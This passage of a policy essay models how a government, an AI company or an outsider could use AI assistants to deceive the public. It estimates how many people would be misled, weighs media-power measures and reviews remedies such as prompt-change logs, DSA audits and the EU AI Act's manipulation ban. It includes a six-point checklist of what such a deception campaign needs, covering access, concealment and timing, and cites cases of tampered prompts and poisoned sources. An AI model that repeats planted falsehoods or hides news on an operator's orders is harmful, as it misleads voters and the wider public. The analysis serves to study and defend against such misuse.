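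Every assistant that users were likely to compare would have to take part. Suppose there were five, and each company had a 70% chance of giving in to government pressure. If they decided independently, the chance that all five would give in would be about 17%. But companies that face the same threat may well make the same decision, just as models with similar training make the same mistakes. If all five always made the same decision, the chance would be 70%.

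### One law, supplier or source for several assistants

The main objection to relying on the number of companies to prevent deception is that a government could bind them all with one law. It would then not need to pay each company what the company could earn from honest reporting, because companies that reported honestly would face a penalty. China's rules for generative AI already set common limits for competing assistants.

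Laws are an imperfect way for a government to make assistants deceive people. If the government publishes a ban, people can tell that the assistants are hiding something, even if they don't know what. A secret order avoids this, but it has to reach every company, and any of them could leak it. Either kind works only on companies that the government can punish, so the government might also have to block foreign assistants.

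A search supplier shared by several assistants, such as Brave, could remove a report without anyone at the AI companies knowing. This would work best on a story that few sites had covered, and would be unlikely to hide widely reported news such as the result of a national vote. There is no recorded case of a supplier deliberately hiding news from several assistants, so the risk remains hypothetical.

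The deceiver could also falsify a source that the assistants rely on. If a government department published a false summary of the pension amendment, and no journalist had read the full text, every assistant might repeat the falsehood even if none was designed to deceive. Outsiders can sometimes do something similar. For example, a Russia-linked video misled both Google's and Microsoft's AI tools.

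In Besley and Prat's model, *n* should therefore be the number of separate points the deceiver must control, which can be smaller than the number of assistants. If five assistants relied on two search suppliers for local news, *n* would be two for a story about a town council. For a national vote, *n* could be far larger, because the deceiver would also have to silence the newspapers and broadcasters whose reports the assistants use.

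## A worked comparison of the two routes to mass deception

Besley and Prat's model puts a price on silencing the press, but it doesn't estimate how many people a deceiver would mislead. A rough estimate for either route multiplies four quantities:

people deceived = people reached × share with no rival source × share who believe the claim × share who still believe it when it matters

Each share applies only to the people left after the previous step. Suppose a false report reaches 1,000 people. If 100 of them have no other source, 60 of those believe it, and 30 still believe it on the day they vote, the operator has deceived 30 people.

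The estimates below are per 100,000 US adults. The country has roughly 270 million adults, so 100 per 100,000 is about 270,000 people.

### The inputs, measured and assumed

| Factor | One company's assistant | Open platforms | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reached | 15%, 3% or 1% of adults, times 46% to 81% | 59% of adults, or a tenth of them | Measured, except the tenth, which is assumed |
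| No rival source | 10% (range 5–30%) | 5% (range 1–15%) | Assumed, with one survey figure as a guide |
| Believe the claim | 60% (range 20–90%) | 30% (range 10–60%) | Assumed |
| Still believe it when it matters | 50% (range 15–90%) | 30% (range 10–70%) | Assumed |

The three figures for assistants are the shares of adults who get news from chatbots at least sometimes, who get it from them often, and who prefer them to any other source, according to Haner's account of the Pew survey. The range for one company's share of that audience comes from ChatGPT, which has 46% of users by Sensor Tower's estimate and 81% of sessions as reported by EconoTimes. Both figures are worldwide and cover all uses, so they are only stand-ins for its share of American news questions. The calculation also overstates reach because it assumes that everyone in the audience asked about the story.

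For open platforms, Pew Research Center's *Social Media and News Fact Sheet* (2026) reports that 59% of US adults get news from social media at least sometimes, including 40% who regularly get it on Facebook and 10% on X. No single post reaches all of them, and most documented influence campaigns reached hardly anyone, so the second case assumes that one in ten sees the claim, which is still a high estimate.

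*Where do people get their news?* (Kennedy and Prat, 2019) is the best guide to the share of people with no rival source. It uses a 2017 survey of more than 72,000 people in 36 countries. In the previous week, 9.4% of the American respondents had used one news source or none, while the average was between six and seven. The 9.4% figure could be too low for assistants, because a person with seven sources may still have only one for an obscure fact. It could also be too high, because people who ask chatbots about the news tend to follow it closely. The value for open platforms is half as large because replies often appear under a post.

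The 60% figure for belief lies between the two survey figures for users' trust in AI news, 44% and 72%. Its low value, 20%, is the top of the 6% to 20% range of persuasion rates that Kennedy and Prat cite from research on elections. The low value for persistence, 15%, is about the share of an AI's effect on opinions that remained after five to ten months in research by Hackenburg and colleagues. Persistence could be much higher for a fact that nobody corrects.

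### What the numbers give

| Case | Reached per 100,000 adults | Deceived, central values | Deceived, all factors low to all high |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assistant, used for news at least sometimes | 6,960–12,150 | 209–365 | 10–2,950 |
| One assistant, used often | 1,390–2,430 | 42–73 | 2–590 |
| One assistant, preferred source | 460–810 | 14–24 | 1–200 |
| AI search summaries, everyone who sees them at least sometimes | 77,000 | 2,310 | 116–18,700 |
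| AI search summaries, one search per news searcher | 9,600 | 288 | 14–2,330 |
| Open platforms, every social media news user sees the claim | 59,000 | 266 | 6–3,720 |
| Open platforms, one in ten sees it | 5,900 | 27 | 1–370 |

With the central values, one controlled assistant would deceive roughly 560,000 to 990,000 adults. That is about as many as a false post would deceive if every social media news user in the country saw it, and 8 to 14 times as many as if one in ten saw it. None of these cases comes near a majority of adults. The highest estimate, with every assumption set in the deceiver's favour, is about 19%.

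The wide case for AI search summaries uses the 77% of adults who, according to Eddy, see them at least sometimes, and assumes that one company controls all the summaries. A more realistic version starts with the 70% of adults who, according to Wang and Reed, get news from search, and assumes that each of them searches for the story once. Xu and colleagues saw an AI Overview on about 14% of trending searches, so about 9,600 in 100,000 adults would see one. That is within the range for a single chatbot company. But Google decides how often the summaries appear, and an owner that wanted to deceive people could show one on every search about the story. Both versions use the assistant's 10% for people with no rival source, which may be too high when newspaper headlines appear on the same page.

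The result for assistants depends most on reach. Counting everyone who uses chatbots at least sometimes, instead of only people who prefer them, multiplies the number deceived by 15. The assumed ranges for rival sources and persistence each change it by a factor of six, and the range for belief changes it by a factor of 4.5. The choice between the two market-share figures changes it by a factor of only 1.7, but both figures measure today's market, so this doesn't mean competition is unimportant. If ten equal companies divided the audience, each owner would have 10% of it instead of 46% to 81%.

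This ranking depends partly on how wide the assumed ranges are. Nobody has measured what share of people have no rival source for a particular fact, and if the true range were 1% to 50%, that factor would matter more than any other.

The formula also leaves out people who hear the truth and believe the falsehood anyway. If 5% of people with a rival source did so, the assistant's total would rise to between 366 and 638 per 100,000, but the total for a post that every social media news user saw would rise to about 1,110. The increase is larger for open platforms because they reach far more people who have other sources. A partisan rumour might therefore deceive more people on social media, while a false report of a dull procedural vote might deceive more through an assistant.

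### Prat's measure of media power

Most people depend on each of their sources to some degree, so counting them as either with or without a rival source is crude. The economist Andrea Prat, who modelled bribed news outlets with Besley, developed a measure that allows for this. *Media Power* (Prat, 2018) defines a media organisation's power as its ability to make voters choose differently than they would if reporting were unbiased.

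The measure starts from attention shares. If someone uses four news sources equally, each has a quarter of that person's attention. A source's attention share, *a*, is the average of these fractions across all voters. *Who Owns the Online Media?* (2026) shows how this differs from audience size by comparing an outlet whose ten readers each follow nine other outlets with one whose two readers read nothing else. The first has ten times 10%, or one full reader's worth of attention, while the second has two.

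Now suppose that candidate B would win a share *s* of the vote if all reporting were unbiased, and that a source with attention share *a* sets out to defeat B. In the worst case B loses that fraction of supporters, and is left with (1 − *a*)*s*. The source can just force a tie when

(1 − *a*)*s* = ½.

B's lead under unbiased reporting would have been *s* − (1 − *s*), or 2*s* − 1. Substituting for *s* gives the largest lead that the source could erase:

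power = *a* / (1 − *a*),

up to a maximum of 100%. Kennedy and Prat treat Fox News and *The Wall Street Journal* as one organisation because of their common ownership, and label it News Corp. In their American data it had an attention share of 10.4% and therefore a power of 11.6%. Facebook reached more people, 52% compared with 46%, but its power was only 6.2% because its users had more other sources.

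The table applies the formula to an assistant that supplies 10%, 50% or 90% of each user's news.

| Share of each user's news from the assistant | Power if every adult uses it | Power if 15% of adults use it | Power if 15% use it and 8.5% of voters are naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 100% | 8.1% | 0.6% |
| 90% | 100% | 15.6% | 1.2% |

If all assistants acted as one and supplied half the news of 15% of adults, they could at most turn a 54–46 defeat into a tie. A single company with 46% to 81% of those users could erase a lead of at most 3.6 to 6.5 points. An assistant that supplied half of every adult's news could decide any election.

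These are upper bounds, because the calculation assumes that voters take biased news at face value and don't switch sources. According to a World Economic Forum account (2014), the index measures the "maximum potential for media power" so that regulators needn't guess at owners' motives.

The last column relaxes this by assuming that only a share *ν* of voters are naive, meaning that they don't notice the bias or correct for it, so the formula uses *νa* in place of *a*. A 2015 draft of Prat's *Media Power* estimates *ν* at about 8.5%, based on the arrival of Fox News on American cable television, which raised the Republican vote by up to 0.7 percentage points. Prat also cites research on newspapers that found no such influence, which implies a naive share of zero, while another study of Fox News implies about six times as much power.

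Using 8.5% as the share who believe the claim would cut the earlier estimate of people deceived by one assistant from 209–365 to 30–52 per 100,000. But the 8.5% figure is for changed votes, so it is a weaker guide to how many people would believe a false fact.

### The break-even

The assistant route deceives more people when the share of its users with no rival source exceeds

*D* / (*R* × *b* × *p*),

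where *D* is the number deceived on open platforms, *R* the number the assistant reaches, *b* the share who believe and *p* the share who still believe when it matters. Keeping *b* at 60% and *p* at 50% gives these thresholds.

| How people use the controlled assistant for news | To beat a post that every social media news user sees | To beat a post that one in ten sees |
|---|---|---|
| At least sometimes | 7–13% | About 1% |
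| Often | 36–64% | 4–6% |
| As their preferred source | Impossible | 11–19% |

A company with 81% of the audience could match a post seen by every social media news user if about 7% of the people who use its assistant for news depended on it alone. If 10% depended on it alone, the assistant would keep its advantage until 27% of them checked the claim with another assistant or a newspaper and got the truth. Against a post seen by one in ten social media news users, it would keep its advantage until 93% of them checked. So a deceiver who already controls the assistant could outdo a campaign of ordinary size even if the assistant's users weren't very dependent on it.

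Attention shares give a stricter test. Facebook's share in 2017 was 5.8%. If the total audience for assistants is 15% of adults, a company with 81% of that audience would have to supply 48% of its users' news to match Facebook's share, and a company with 46% would have to supply 83%. Few users seem to depend on assistants that heavily. In 2026, 31% of US adults often got news from television, according to MediaPost's *Less Than Two-Thirds Of Americans Get News From TV* (2026), compared with the 3% who often got it from chatbots. However, the 5.8% was for Facebook as a whole, which only its owner could fully exploit, while a person posting there controls a tiny part of it.

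The market shares in all these calculations may not match attention shares. *Who Owns the Online Media?* found a correlation of 69% between the two for news sites in its sample of Twitter users, so a company with a large market share usually, but not always, has a large attention share. Nobody has published attention shares for AI assistants.

### What a believable plan would need

A claim that somebody could deceive the public through an assistant should specify who would do it, what they would change and which falsehood they would spread. It should also establish six things:

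1. Access: the deceiver can change the model, its instructions or its sources. If an outsider had only a 5% chance of gaining control, the expected number deceived would fall to between 10 and 18 per 100,000, fewer than the 27 for a post that one in ten saw. The outsider would need a chance of roughly 7% to 13% to break even.
2. Reach: enough people ask about this subject while the false answer is in place.
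3. Exclusivity: a large share of them won't learn the fact elsewhere in time.
4. Belief: the claim is plausible and fits what those people already know.
5. Concealment: nobody exposes the change, or the exposure doesn't reach the people deceived.
6. Time: the false belief lasts until the person has voted, signed or done whatever the deceiver wants.

The plan can fail if any one of these quantities is too low, because they are multiplied together. A company with perfect access and a huge audience would deceive nobody about an event that all its users had watched on television.

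Governments also differ more in access than in any other requirement. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Measuring and Protecting Media Plurality in the Digital Age* compares countries by the audience share of their five largest newspapers. The most senior elected official stayed in office for about five years on average where that share was below 75%, and for more than ten years where it was higher. This fits the idea that governments can capture a concentrated press more easily, but long-serving leaders may also have caused the concentration.

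### Election day and a falsehood kept up for a year

Suppose that on the morning of an election, an assistant falsely reports that a candidate has withdrawn. The relevant audience is people who turn to chatbots when news breaks. In 2025, 36% of American adults went first to a news organisation for breaking news, 28% to a search engine, 19% to social media and 1% to a chatbot, according to Pew figures given in Media Confidential's *Where Do Americans Turn First for Breaking News?* (2026).

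For the year-long falsehood, the audience is the 35% of adults who ever get news from chatbots, and we assume that one in ten of them asks about the subject. The table covers both a headline, such as the result of the invented pension vote, and a detail, such as the amendment that few outlets explain. For the open route, we assume that one in ten of the relevant social media users sees the claim. All the percentages in the table are assumed.

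| Case | Reached per 100,000 | No rival source | Believe | Still believe | Deceived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Election day, one assistant | 460–810 | 30% | 60% | 90% | 75–131 |
| Election day, social media post | 1,900 | 15% | 30% | 90% | 77 |
| Headline for a year, one assistant | 1,620–2,840 | 2% | 60% | 10% | 2–3 |
| Headline for a year, social media | 5,900 | 2% | 30% | 10% | 4 |
| Detail for a year, one assistant | 1,620–2,840 | 50% | 60% | 80% | 390–680 |
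| Detail for a year, social media | 5,900 | 25% | 30% | 50% | 221 |

On election day the two routes are roughly equal. The deceiver benefits from the timing, because corrections may arrive after people have decided not to vote, but limited reach is a weakness. If half the people deceived by the assistant supported the candidate and all of those supporters stayed at home, the candidate would lose about 40 to 65 votes for every 100,000 adults. That would matter only in an extremely close race, and some of those supporters would already have voted by post.

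AI search summaries could deceive far more people that day. If Google showed a false summary to the 28% who go first to a search engine, and 15% of them had no rival source, it would deceive about 2,270 people per 100,000. Google would first have to drop its policy of withholding summaries from some breaking-news searches, and reporters would probably notice the change.

Neither route can sustain a false headline for a year. Between four and eight million people would get the false answer from the assistant. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of exposing it, about 40 to 80 would. Almost everyone else would hear the true result from somebody.

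ARELATIVELY small detail like this is the kind of fact best suited to deception through an assistant. Under these assumptions, one company would leave between one and two million adults with a false belief about the amendment, two or three times as many as a social media campaign would. The plan would fail if a few pension specialists asked the assistant about the amendment and noticed the error, or if the government wrote to the people affected before they made any decisions about retirement.

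## Rules and audits proposed to disperse control or make it visible

A falsehood about the pension amendment would mislead many people only if the assistant had a large audience and nobody noticed the error. Regulators and researchers have proposed ways to shrink any one company's audience, to help outsiders notice tampering, and to punish it. Most of the rules now in force exist to protect publishers' income and Google's competitors, so any protection they offer against deception is a side effect.

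### Spreading users across more assistants

Gemini's popularity on Android phones, where it is the default, suggests that many people use whatever assistant comes with their phone. In July 2026, the European Union addressed this under its Digital Markets Act, a law on the largest online platforms. According to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), Google must give rival AI services equal access to the Android features that its own services use. Search Engine Land reports that Europeans will be able to call up their preferred assistant by voice and have it carry out tasks in apps, with the first changes due in July 2027.

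In January 2026, the CMA, Britain's competition regulator, proposed to make choice screens a legal requirement on Android phones and to introduce them in the Chrome browser. People use these screens to pick a default search service. The CMA has since imposed three other requirements on Google, but choice screens remain a proposal, according to *The tiger awakes*, an overview by the law firm Steptoe. Google argued that the proposals as a whole would cause "decision fatigue" and offered to show redesigned screens during phone setup. KGI (2026), a technology-policy institute at Georgetown University, objected instead that the package would do little to open up the channels through which rivals reach users.

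A US court has restricted some of the exclusive and default deals through which Google distributes its search engine. Steptoe notes that the judgment extends in some respects to generative AI products and that appeals are under way.

Better access for rivals would reduce the number of people one owner could mislead, but someone who switched from Gemini to Claude would still be asking only one assistant.

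A second assistant is also a better check if it doesn't rely on the first one's search results. Another EU decision from July requires Google to share anonymised search data with competitors, including AI chatbots that search the web, according to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*. *Google loses fight to strip 90%+ of unique queries* (Rijo, 2026) reports that rivals will get daily records at prices based on cost. Google had wanted to remove more than 90% of unique queries on privacy grounds, since a rare search can identify the person who typed it.

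With this data, a rival could improve its own ranking of the news. The American judgment also requires Google to share some data, and to provide certain competitors with ready-made search results, which is called syndication. Syndication makes it easier to launch a new assistant, but each assistant that relied on it would depend on Google's ranking. The number of companies would therefore grow faster than the number of places a deceiver had to control.

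### Keeping more newsrooms in the answers

Since June 2026, a British order has required Google to let publishers withhold their articles from its AI answers without losing their place in ordinary results. The order, the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), covers AI Overviews, the Gemini assistant and the use of articles to train models. PPC Land's *UK regulator forces Google to give publishers AI opt out rights today* reports that Google had nine months to add controls for individual pages. Many publishers had asked for separate controls for each AI feature and didn't get them. Steptoe adds that the order doesn't require Google to pay publishers.

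In October, Turkey's competition board issued an interim order requiring Google to let news sites leave AI Overviews but stay in search (Rijo, 2026, *Turkey forces Google to let news sites exit AI Overviews*). The European Commission opened an antitrust investigation in December 2025 into whether Google underpays publishers or sets unfair terms for those who want to stay out of its summaries, according to DW. Complex cases of this kind can take up to five years, according to *From Crisis to Renewal* (2026), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface.

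Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use*, sets out the main objection to opt-outs. A publisher that stays in gives readers less reason to visit its site, but one that opts out may vanish from the part of the page that people see first. Opting out is worse for protecting readers against deception because, like blocking crawlers, it leaves fewer careful reports to contradict a false one.

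Licensing would keep newspapers in AI answers and pay them for it. IPPR's *AI's got news for you* (2026) recommends a licensing market that supports many publishers, along with more reliable and transparent AI tools and new ways to fund journalism. In March 2026, members of the European Parliament called for collective licences negotiated sector by sector, which could include small publishers that couldn't get a deal alone. Their report isn't binding, and the CMA has put off requiring Google to negotiate fair payment.

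Licensing fees could also make newspapers reluctant to expose the companies that pay them. Interface proposes public or "democratic" funding, such as Denmark's subsidies for private news, which would make newsrooms financially independent of the platforms. Public money can make newsrooms rely on the government instead, so its value as a safeguard depends on who distributes it.

Carragher and Carley want to extend traditional antitrust rules to AI systems. They point out that the usual tools for protecting media diversity, such as merger review and limits on licences, are national and apply to owners, while the largest differences they found were between AI systems that operate worldwide. They estimate that ownership concentration would rise by 26.3% in the median country if AI Overviews handled all ordinary searches and attention followed citations.

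Carragher and Carley's proposal has no legal force yet. It would be harder to apply than merger review, which starts when two companies sign a deal. Google can change which outlets it cites without one, so a regulator would have to monitor citations continuously and decide how much concentration was too much. Carragher and Carley also say their AI findings suggest hypotheses to test with long-term data, which is a weak basis for a new legal power.

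### Letting outsiders see changes

The simplest way to expose a dishonest instruction is to publish the system prompt with a dated log of every change. Such publication is still mostly voluntary. xAI began publishing Grok's prompts after the "white genocide" episode, and Anthropic publishes part of Claude's. The US order on "woke AI" lets companies that sell to federal agencies meet part of its neutrality requirement by disclosing a model's system prompt, but disclosure to an agency doesn't make the prompt public.

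Companies can object that publishing their assistants' prompts helps people get around safeguards. A dishonest company could also publish one prompt and run another, so someone with access to its systems would have to check that the two match.

Britain has the closest thing to a compulsory change log. Under the CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), Google must rank results by objective criteria, including in AI answers. It must also give 30 business days' notice of significant ranking changes that publishers can respond to, such as a new spam policy, and 15 days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain. Google had asked for the shorter period, arguing that delays would expose users to more spam and malware.

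A notice duty helps even though nobody would announce a plan to hide the pension amendment. Investigators could show that Google broke the rule by proving that it made a significant change without notice, which is much easier than proving that it meant to deceive anyone. Steptoe adds that companies harmed by a breach can sue for damages or an injunction, and a lawsuit might reveal internal records that outsiders otherwise lack.

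The British rule would probably miss a small deception, though. It exempts minor everyday changes, and Google must tell the CMA about complaints over a change only if at least 50 publishers complain within 30 business days. If only two outlets had explained the amendment and Google dropped both reports, at most two publishers would have reason to complain.

Interface also proposes "nutrition labels" that would show what kinds of sources an answer draws on and let users choose between them. A label could show a Russian speaker that half of an answer about Ukraine came from state media. It would help much less with omissions, because it wouldn't list the reports the assistant left out. No law requires such labels, though the CMA requires Google to attribute articles clearly and link to them. Two of the brief's three authors work at IPPR, so the two organisations' similar recommendations are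 not independent.

The EU has gone furthest in giving researchers access to companies' internal data. On 31 August 2026 it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, its main law on online platforms and search engines (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The law will require OpenAI to assess and reduce risks to elections and fundamental rights by January 2027. OpenAI must also submit to independent audits, and its risk assessment must cover media pluralism (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). Approved researchers will be able to request OpenAI's internal data. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is already using the same right to study whether Google's AI Overviews harm media pluralism.

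The designation may not cover all of ChatGPT. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, argues that it applies only to the part that retrieves pages, not to the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI has to assess, but the Commission hasn't settled the question. Either part could omit a story. If the search finds the report of the pension vote but the model leaves it out, an audit of the search alone wouldn't detect the omission.

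Researchers without special approval have a right only to publicly accessible data, which is of little use when an assistant's answers are private. They would still have to put their own questions to the assistant, as the BBC and its partners did. Interface wants regulators to track the diversity of outlets cited and the error rate in AI summaries. Regular figures would show a broad shift in an assistant's sources, but they would barely change if the assistant left out one story.

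### Bans on manipulation

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

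An assistant that falsely told voters a candidate had withdrawn might well meet these conditions. A missing amendment is a harder case, because prosecutors would have to show that the omission was a technique rather than the result of a poor search, and that it changed what people did. The ban could deter a company's lawyers and managers, but it doesn't help anyone find the deception.

Britain has no close equivalent. Interface notes that Ofcom, the communications regulator, treats AI-generated content like human content and concentrates on what is illegal or harmful. A false report of a vote may not fall into either category. Britain requires smart TVs to give public service broadcasters a prominent place, but that rule doesn't cover AI answers.

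### Who would decide what is neutral

A duty of neutrality would go further than a ban on deception, because an answer can be accurate and still favour one side. But a state able to require neutral answers could influence every assistant at once. For example, officials could declare it biased to mention that the government lost a vote, and so remove the vote from the answers of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude without having to bribe or threaten each company. If the state imposes no such duty, however, each owner keeps the same power over its own assistant, and an owner with most of the market is not accountable to any elected official.

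British broadcasting is the best argument for requiring assistants to be impartial. Ofcom has long required broadcasters to cover politics with "due impartiality", and they still regularly carry reports that embarrass the government. But when a bulletin is disputed, everyone can argue about the same recording. A regulator of assistants would judge millions of private answers, and would have much more freedom to choose which ones to complain about.

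Several companies asked the CMA to define "objective" ranking by standards that outsiders could verify. The CMA declined, saying the plain meaning was clear enough. That may work for ranking hotels, but reasonable people disagree about what an objective account of a pension reform would include, so whoever interprets the word would decide what to include. Regulators can also come under pressure. Interface points out that the British government has removed the CMA's chair and steered the authority towards promoting growth.

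In the United States, the order on "woke AI" applies only to what the government buys. A general neutrality rule would probably face a constitutional challenge. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court indicated that a state can't make large social networks change which posts they show merely to improve the balance of opinion. Courts might treat an assistant's answers differently.

The risk that a government will abuse a rule depends largely on how much the rule leaves to officials' judgement. A court can check a reported vote result against Parliament's record, but it has no comparable record for deciding whether a summary is balanced. Disclosure leaves officials even less to decide, because opposition parties, newspapers and rival companies can judge a published prompt for themselves. This favours compulsory disclosure and a narrow ban on deliberate falsehoods over a general duty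 of neutrality, especially where courts and regulators are easy to pressure. However, a narrow ban would still allow most omissions.

### What would have exposed the known cases sooner

| Case | Most useful measure | Its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, February 2025 | Public log of prompt changes | Might have saved a few days |
| Grok, May 2025 | The same log, with a second person's approval for each change | The odd replies gave the change away within hours anyway |
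| Grok, July 2025 | Log of everything the software sends to the model | The published prompt alone would have missed the old instructions that returned |
| Google, autumn 2025 | Researchers' access to records of when summaries appear | More likely to explain the gap than to find it sooner |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | A visible notice whenever a limit applies | Anthropic's own document revealed the limits within hours |
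| America.gov, September 2026 | Published instructions with dated changes | Chance or stored answers could still have caused some refusals |
| Chinese assistants | Repeated audits in Chinese, checked against foreign reporting | Little help with events that only state media covered |
| Pravda network | Source labels and frequent audits | Someone must first identify the network's sites |

Logs would have helped with half of these cases, most of all America.gov, where outsiders still don't know whether anyone changed the chatbot's instructions. The British rules wouldn't have required a log, since they apply only to Google's search business and its use of publishers' content.

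A log wouldn't reveal an omission that a company had trained into the model, because the log would contain no instruction for it. Auditors could find such an omission only by starting from the news, as Bridgman and Owen did, or by learning from an employee where to look.
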